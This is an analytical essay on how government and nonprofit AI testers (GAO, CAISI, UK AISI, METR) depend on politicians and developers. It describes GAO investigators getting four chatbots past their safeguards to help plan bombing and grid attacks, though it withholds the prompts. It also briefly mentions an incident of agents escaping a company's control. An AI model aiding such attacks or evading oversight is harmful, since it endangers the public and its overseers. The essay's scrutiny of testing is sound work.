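In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, posed as ordinary users and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. The companies didn't know about the test, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. They had no agreement with GAO that they could withdraw from, and GAO reports to Congress instead of the White House.

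GAO randomly assigned two products to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted at first, but investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours. The report is dated 16 October, and GAO released it on 18 November. It is 61 pages long, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) names the four chatbots but leaves their names out of the detailed findings, MeriTalk reports. For example, readers can learn that one chatbot suggested a specific hotel as a target, but not which chatbot did so. GAO also withheld its prompts and techniques because publishing them could help other people repeat the experiments, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

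Withholding the prompts is easy to defend, but withholding the names protects the companies more than the public. GAO ran only one test per product and gave the products different scenarios, so it agreed with Anthropic that the results could not support comparisons. Readers would probably have ranked the products anyway, which is an argument for withholding the names. But GAO could have printed them with a warning against comparisons, and customers could then have asked the right company about a particular failure.

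The secrecy also made the findings harder to use. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would have been useful. An outside expert would need the transcripts to settle these disputes.

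Because GAO worked independently, it could only test products that were already on sale with their safeguards on. It therefore could not have warned anyone before a launch or measured what a model could do without its filters. OpenAI replied that the tests had used an older version of ChatGPT and that its newer model refused more of the same requests. Nobody outside the company had verified that claim in the report.

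### When is secrecy reasonable?

Criminals can use a report that explains how to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and even a vague description of a weakness may help them find it. GAO staff debated whether to publish at all, even though the agency had no commercial relationship to protect. Kevin Walsh, who directs its IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that staying silent would have been like "putting your head in the sand" (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*).

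Another reason for caution is that developers give the institutes access voluntarily. A company is less likely to hand over a model without safeguards, or a list of known weaknesses, if it expects to read about the model's weaknesses in the news before it can fix them. An institute that published everything it found might soon lose much of its access.

But this argument is a much better reason for delay and careful editing than for publishing nothing. UK AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, and by July it was running later models from both companies with the cyber filters switched off, so public reports had evidently not ended the cooperation. Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 in September shows that access remained fragile, but it is not by itself evidence that publication was the cause.

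The argument for secrecy is weaker still for basic facts about the testing. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, says in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" while the government keeps its framework and evaluations private. Officials could withhold every dangerous prompt and still disclose how long they had each model, what kind of access they got, and whether they found a problem that the developer had not fixed by the launch.

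## How can politics cut off or silence a government tester?

Politicians can weaken a government tester by stopping its reports, replacing its director, keeping it short of money, or pressing developers not to give it their models. In 2026 the Trump administration removed a CAISI director within days, halted the centre's reports, and reportedly asked American companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Congress funded CAISI at a fraction of the British level.

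### CAISI's changes of mission and leadership

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made "demonstrable risks" CAISI's focus when he renamed it in June 2025. The phrase was still on the centre's website in July 2026, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. This focus suits tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, where testers can show what a model does. It is less suited to studying dangers that no one has yet observed. In practice, the centre's testing and research seem to have continued much as before.

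British ministers had done something similar four months earlier. UK AISI's stated goal at its founding was to explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to Jackson (2025) in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. When the government renamed the institute, it ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Both governments announced these decisions openly, so critics could object, but CAISI's next changes were harder to follow.

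In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. Transformer reported that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Several outlets agree that Burns was forced out within days, but the reason comes from press reports.

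That reason could be legitimate, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer and its competitors, and a government might not want someone in that position. But the administration evidently didn't object to everyone who had worked for an AI company. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow their developers' intentions, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July. The two men may have been treated differently because a director has more power than a head of AI safety, or because of the quarrel with Anthropic.

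Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over CAISI the same month. He was in charge when the Commerce Department deleted the announcement of the May agreements and when officials halted CAISI's reports in June. On 20 July a department spokesperson confirmed that he had resigned but gave no reason. Nobody has shown that the White House pushed him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI and still held both jobs in November.

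By then, officials at the centre had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November. The article cited two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff.

The article does not name the office. A month earlier, President Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It is unclear whether CAISI's staff were reporting to the force.

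An informal reporting line leaves outsiders little to examine. If the commerce secretary formally orders CAISI to drop a test, there may be a document that Congress can demand, but a White House aide who asks for a change over the phone may leave no record. The Associated Press quotes critics who fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, but it reports no case where they did.

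### How much money do the institutes have?

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which brings CAISI's 2026 budget to about $15 million, a little over a sixth of UK AISI's. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

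UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. People in Washington rate CAISI's technical staff highly, but if four companies release important models in the same month, CAISI may have to choose which ones to test properly. It also has fewer people to build new tests as the old ones go out of date.

Politicians can weaken CAISI without cutting its budget, because the loan covers only two years. If Congress doesn't replace the money, the centre will shrink without anyone having to explain why. There is no evidence so far that politicians have withheld money to punish CAISI for a finding. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so developers don't necessarily want it underfunded.

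### Did CAISI's findings count in June 2026?

Access, staff and money help a government tester little if decision-makers ignore its results. The clearest example is the order of 12 June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which RUSI reports barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models.

The dispute was partly technical, because Anthropic suggested that the jailbreak behind the order worked only for some kinds of request. CAISI was well placed to investigate this. Its testers could have tried the jailbreak on a range of dangerous tasks, measured how often it succeeded, and checked whether it gave attackers anything they couldn't get from another model. The centre apparently tested the model shortly beforehand, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the technology could do.

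Even so, Transformer concludes that CAISI played only a minor part in the decision. The Commerce Department formally made it, but the outcome depended on a struggle among people the president listened to. They included David Sacks, his former AI adviser; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; Wiles; several business leaders; and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico had listed seven officials who took part in the early discussions, and none of them worked at CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

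Politics also shaped the administration's reversal. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House economic official pushed for terms friendlier to the industry. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. Under the settlement, as summarised in a headline on ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access. Political pressure can therefore give government testers access to a company's models as well as take it away.

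This account depends heavily on unnamed sources, and people who lose an argument inside government often tell journalists that nobody listened to the experts. CAISI's results could also have reached the officials in a briefing note, even if none of its staff attended their meetings. The public can't check this because CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments. But Transformer also found that CAISI had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In both cases, the government's main technical testers appear to have had little say in what happened to a model they were supposed to assess.

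### How UK AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1

In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. On 16 June, four days after the American order, a minister said in a House of Lords debate that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. Less than three months later, Anthropic released a new version of Mythos without giving it to the institute.

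Some of what followed is on the record and some comes only from the press:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI has not tested | The Financial Times reported it, and UK AISI's director later acknowledged the lack of access in a letter |
| By 24 September | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI does | Politico reported it, quoting an unnamed US official, and an unnamed British official confirmed it to Bloomberg |
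| By 11 October | The White House drops the request | The Telegraph reported it |
| 12 October | AI minister Kanishka Narayan says UK AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | He said it publicly |

Anthropic announced that it was making Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of US organisations. It said it was working with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This suggests that the government had some influence over who could use the model, but it doesn't establish that officials told Anthropic to leave out UK AISI. Bloomberg reported that the company gave the institute no explanation.

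Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" and that his institute was in daily contact with Anthropic and other companies. He also confirmed that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

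The official's letter was the clearest statement of what Britain had lost, because ministers had said so little. On 9 September Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the withheld model in Parliament. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. A government that depends on American goodwill has a reason not to complain in public, and staying quiet may be good diplomacy.

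Parliament also had trouble questioning the institute itself. *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter from the committee's chair to de Zoete dated 7 September, complained that UK AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then offered a date when members would be away. This may just have been bad scheduling, but a select committee is one of the few bodies that can press a government tester for answers in public.

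#### What the White House asked for

The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was also reportedly behind the halt to CAISI's reports. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

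UK AISI's recent access doesn't necessarily contradict that. US officials may have finished with GPT-6 Astra before British testers received it. The request was about the order of testing, not a permanent ban on British access.

Having to wait for another government's agencies can effectively exclude a tester. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before launch, and UK AISI can't have it until American agencies have finished with it. If they take 25 days and the launch date doesn't move, UK AISI gets five days. If they take all 30, it gets no access before launch.

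The request was not a legal order, so companies could in principle have ignored it. But three months earlier, the government had taken two of Anthropic's models away from customers. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats the request as the reason UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed it.

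The policy may also have reduced the quality of testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI (reported in The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). If he is right, testing by CAISI alone is a poor substitute for testing by both institutes.

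#### How the access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, who instead credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together.

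In his speech the next day, Narayan said Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The word "retain" suggests that Britain never lost access, and ministers had never confirmed a loss beyond Mythos 5.1. Narayan did not list all the models UK AISI was testing, according to a Reuters report carried by the Indian Express. The one he named came from Google, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't show that those two companies had begun sharing their newest models again.

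Narayan said of the arrangement that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he was nevertheless very confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, is more pessimistic. He wrote in September that any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". In his view, the American government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a foreign institute that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern them from abroad. The October reversal shows that Britain can still regain access, but it took a minister's lobbying and, by his own account, help from the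 king. UK AISI had previously received that access routinely.

### The case for political control

Elected governments have good reasons to direct their testing agencies. Somebody has to decide whether scarce staff should study cyber attacks or social bias, and voters can remove a minister who chooses badly but not a director whom nobody supervises. The American request also had a defensible purpose. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, a government may reasonably want to repair its own systems before more people, including allies, use the model.

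Close ties to political leaders can also make a tester more effective. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer argues that UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI, partly because it works with regulators and agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

On 30 November UK AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. They wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham cited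 the letter before a parliamentary committee the same day.

He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said UK AISI would publish proposals for international standards. Many independent researchers had given similar warnings, but few could expect a prime minister to base policy on them.

But the institute published the letter because Burnham asked it to, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The letter supported the international agreement he wanted to negotiate. A letter saying that his government had ignored a dangerous model would better test whether UK AISI can publish what it thinks.

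By early November, CAISI's new reporting line had brought it no visible gain in prominence or money. The optimistic view is that working closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy and executive discretion. He argued that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

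The argument from democracy supports a government's right to choose what its testers study and how to act on their findings, but it is a poor argument for letting the government hide them. Voters can't judge whether an administration was right to approve or restrict a model if the same administration decides whether they see the evidence.

### Would a law protect CAISI?

The AI Security and Innovation Act was one of lawmakers' two main proposals in July 2026 for writing CAISI's duties into law. It would give the centre a legal basis, raise its funding to $20 million a year, and require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority. The House science committee worked on the bill in late June.

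The more ambitious Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted, would authorise $100 million, move CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license the independent organisations that audit AI models. Large developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The lawmakers had not introduced the bill by July. A dispute over its limits on state laws had nearly ended its chances in that Congress, so they were trying to pass parts of it separately.

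A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but how well it protected the centre from lesser pressure would depend on what Congress put in it.

**Appointments.** Establishing CAISI in law would not by itself have kept Burns in the job. Congress would also have to give the director a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissal, and an administration might argue in court that those limits intrude on the president's powers. A more modest rule could require the commerce secretary to tell Congress why a director was dismissed and to nominate a replacement within a few months. A director could still be fired for political reasons, but an acting director could not stay in the post indefinitely without explanation.

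**Budget.** A statute can authorise spending, but Congress normally has to provide the money in a separate decision. In June, lawmakers wanted to authorise more than $20 million for CAISI, but House rules stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee in charge of spending. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the smaller bill would let CAISI do much the same work, slightly better and on a slightly larger scale. A long-term appropriation would give CAISI more security, though a later Congress could still take the money back.

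Legal status doesn't by itself give an agency the right to publish. Transformer's account of the two bills mentions no duty to release results. To limit political interference, a law would have to require specific disclosures, such as an unclassified summary within 30 days of each model's release and a note of anything officials had removed. Officials could still classify important findings, but they would have to do so case by case, and Congress would know that a report existed.

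**Pressure on developers.** Making CAISI a permanent office would not require any company to give it access to a model. For that, Congress would need to create a legal right of access, with a minimum testing period and a penalty for refusing. This right would help only CAISI, and if the law also let American testers go first, UK AISI could end up with less time than it has now.

The Mythos and Fable case showed that officials didn't have to listen to CAISI, and a statute could address that too. Congress could require the commerce secretary to obtain the centre's written assessment before restricting a model on safety grounds, and to explain any decision that went against it. The secretary would keep the final say, so elected leaders would remain in charge.

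The British government once planned a bill to make UK AISI an "arm's length" body, according to Jackson, but at the end of November 2026 the institute's website still listed it as part of a government department. More independence might protect its appointments and publications, but it would not make an American company share a model.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, which would give companies that want British customers a strong reason to cooperate. Such a law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had released it only to organisations in the United States.

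## How dependent are nonprofit testers on the companies they test?

Although no minister can dismiss METR's staff or stop its reports, METR can study an unreleased model only while the developer agrees to share it. The developer can let an agreement run out without explaining why. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR listed companies being "keen to work with us" among the factors that would decide whether it kept testing models for them.

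### What the company controls

A developer decides who tests its model, what they may examine and how long they have. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its test to fit, and then got only four days.

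Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio could have declined to test Astra, but OpenAI could then have launched it without SecureBio's testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power".

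Testers also depend on the developer for evidence. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. They could not have asked about missing data that they had no way of detecting. There was also so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reports.

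If a company drops a tester, the public may never find out. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists relationships with developers among the things staff may have to keep confidential. Suppose METR writes a critical private report on a company's model, and the company does not invite it back to test the next one. That model then comes out without a METR assessment, as many models do, and the public can't tell whether the company refused, METR was busy, or neither side suggested a test.

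### How a report can soften without a veto

No company could veto METR's Frontier Risk Report, but METR's concern for its working relationships affected which redactions it contested. METR also left out some unflattering claims, which it described as neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

It is normal to leave out weak, marginal claims, but a tester may bias its report if it asks for stronger evidence when a claim is unflattering to the company. For example, one interview might suggest that a company's monitoring caught a misbehaving agent within minutes, and another that staff ignored the monitoring alerts for a whole weekend. If the tester prints the first claim but holds back the second until it can find logs, the monitoring will look better than the evidence warrants, even if everything in the report is true. METR does not say that it did anything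 like this, and nothing shows that it did, but readers can't check because they can't see the claims it left out.

METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback, Reuters reports, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The two nonprofits said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

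That worry goes beyond self-interest. If OpenAI had opened its records and got worse publicity than a rival that kept its records closed, the next company to lose control of its agents might well have investigated itself in private. Still, METR and Redwood were thinking about future access while they decided how to describe their findings. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

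Developers can be even more directly involved in short summaries of model tests. METR disclosed that Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR approved the final text, so Anthropic could not attribute to METR anything it had not accepted. But readers of the finished summary can't tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic changed.

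### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters.

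The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which seems a sensible precaution. Another was to have the company's employees observe the evaluators. That would make it hard for engineers to speak to evaluators in confidence.

In September, evaluators published a letter setting out their own minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

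By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, one person told Reuters. A week later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that the company had become more open in the negotiations, but it is unclear why. Reuters did not publish its account of the talks until the week of Anthropic's announcement, so the article can't have caused a shift that had begun by 8 October, though the reporters' questions might have. The evaluators' letter and Amodei's public promise may have mattered too.

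Anthropic told Reuters that the report of it seeking significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it said, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company.

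This gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable. A small nonprofit such as SecureBio, whose terms Anthropic will reconsider after its current review, may hesitate to argue with Anthropic over a critical paragraph. Anthropic could reduce the problem by saying in advance what a new evaluator must do to earn the right to publish freely.

OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This answers only part of the allegation, because a company can control much of a report's content through redactions alone, especially if it also decides what counts as confidential. A separate source told Reuters that information about a model's risks often overlaps with what companies consider crucial intellectual property.

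### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

While these talks continued, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on the incident, and was urging AI companies to agree not to build models whose chain of thought people could no longer read.

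The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR had hired as a contractor for the Hugging Face work. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

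OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, says the investigation found more than the researchers had disclosed and that the decisions to fire them "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

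Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said the company told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Both men deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information.

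CNBC (2026) reports that both believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators. By their own accounts, OpenAI gave them that explanation, but they suspected it was partly or wholly an excuse. Korbak wrote that he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and said the three had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

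Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier. She said that in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, but the article does not say what was.

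Outsiders can't tell who is right. By late October OpenAI had not said publicly what information the researchers had mishandled, and the three said they had never received a written explanation. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. The best evidence for either side may have been lost when the messages disappeared. OpenAI says using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the firings, while Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't easily publish, since employment disputes involve privacy and legal risk.

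Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they make outside testing harder. Evaluators need employees to tell them about internal problems they don't know about. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. An engineer who isn't sure whether she may tell METR about a broken monitoring system can protect her job by saying nothing. METR's ability to dispute redactions doesn't help if it never learns of the problem.

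In April 2024 the company fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The three fired safety researchers wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, asking the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to state clearly how employees may work with them, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi called the quality of those rules a key early test. The agreements OpenAI signed in November let assessors speak only to pre-approved employees, a clear rule that excludes most of the people who might have relevant information.

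Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to break with METR. It did not, and METR was one of the four assessors in November. METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings. It may have wanted to stay out of someone else's employment dispute, but it was also negotiating for access to OpenAI's models at about that time.

### Who pays the testers?

METR refuses payment for its risk assessments and says it has never taken funding from AI companies. But the companies give it a "significant" number of free tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. METR says it uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for assessments. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that the free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

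METR could pay its staff without any developer's help. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, according to CNBC, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years, but they suggest that METR could survive losing a developer's goodwill. It would lose evidence about that company's models, and possibly the free tokens the company provides.

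Donors can also create conflicts of interest. METR lists UK AISI among its funders, so it would be assessing a donor if it carried out the planned review of the institute's July incident. This is a smaller problem than a developer paying for its own assessment, since UK AISI is one funder among many, but METR should disclose the funding in any review it publishes.

METR has tightened its rules on donations from developers' staff. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Developers' staff could still have provided a large part of METR's budget under that limit. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

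Ties between staff are harder to regulate. Barnes wrote that METR competes with the companies for researchers, so an evaluator may be assessing former colleagues or a possible future employer. People on both sides also write papers together. Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on reading models' chains of thought, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Shared experience helps evaluators understand what they are looking at and get quick answers, but it can also make them slower to think badly of people they know. Sometimes the ties cause trouble for the company. METR has since hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI investigators named as the suspected recipient of the company's secrets.

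Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our norms*. It does not accept payment that depends on the result, or separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. These rules would exclude an assessor who owned shares in OpenAI but not one who hoped to work there. They also can't remove the incentive to keep a customer, which may matter more now that Apollo is a public benefit corporation with investors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described an auditor's worry after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

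The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, has closer commercial ties to the company it tests. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. If Accenture's evaluators published something damaging, they could hurt sales of a product their employer helps to sell.

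Evaluators anticipated this problem. According to Tom's Guide, an open letter, apparently the one Hinton signed, argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. NPR found that the press releases about the Accenture partnership did not mention the potential conflict of interest. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

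thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its investors now know that OpenAI is a possible buyer.

Government licensing might help, because evaluators would then have to satisfy an official as well as their clients. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". California enacted two laws in September 2026, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Licensing could set minimum standards, but if companies still chose and paid their evaluators, they could favour the most lenient licensed ones.

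### Which protections have worked?

Publishing the terms of a test has already been useful. SecureBio disclosed that it had four days with Astra, and METR disclosed that Anthropic could edit METR's summary of Opus 5.5, so readers know to give both results less weight. The evidence that disclosure gets testers better terms is weaker. OpenAI gave SecureBio a fifth of the time that the evaluators' standard recommends, although it must have expected people to find out.

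The right to discuss redactions was partly tested in November, when METR disclosed that Anthropic had made heavy redactions. The redacted evidence stayed secret, but Anthropic had to defend its decision in public. METR's embedded team had a stronger right to call a redaction unjustified, but nobody yet knew whether the team would use it or how Anthropic would react.

Having several testers at one company could discourage each from being too lenient, since a mild report would look odd next to a harsh one. This requires at least two of them to study the same question separately. OpenAI gave its four assessors different subjects, and at Anthropic only METR has employee-level access. METR and Redwood both investigated the Hugging Face incident, but they wrote a joint report.

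Reputation gives nonprofits another reason to speak up. METR depends on donors who want independent evidence, and it could lose many of them if they learned that it had kept quiet about a serious danger. This incentive is strong when other people know the same facts and might reveal them, but much weaker when only the tester and the company know and a contract keeps both silent. METR's willingness to describe its own restraint is a good sign, but it doesn't show what METR would do if speaking out meant losing access.

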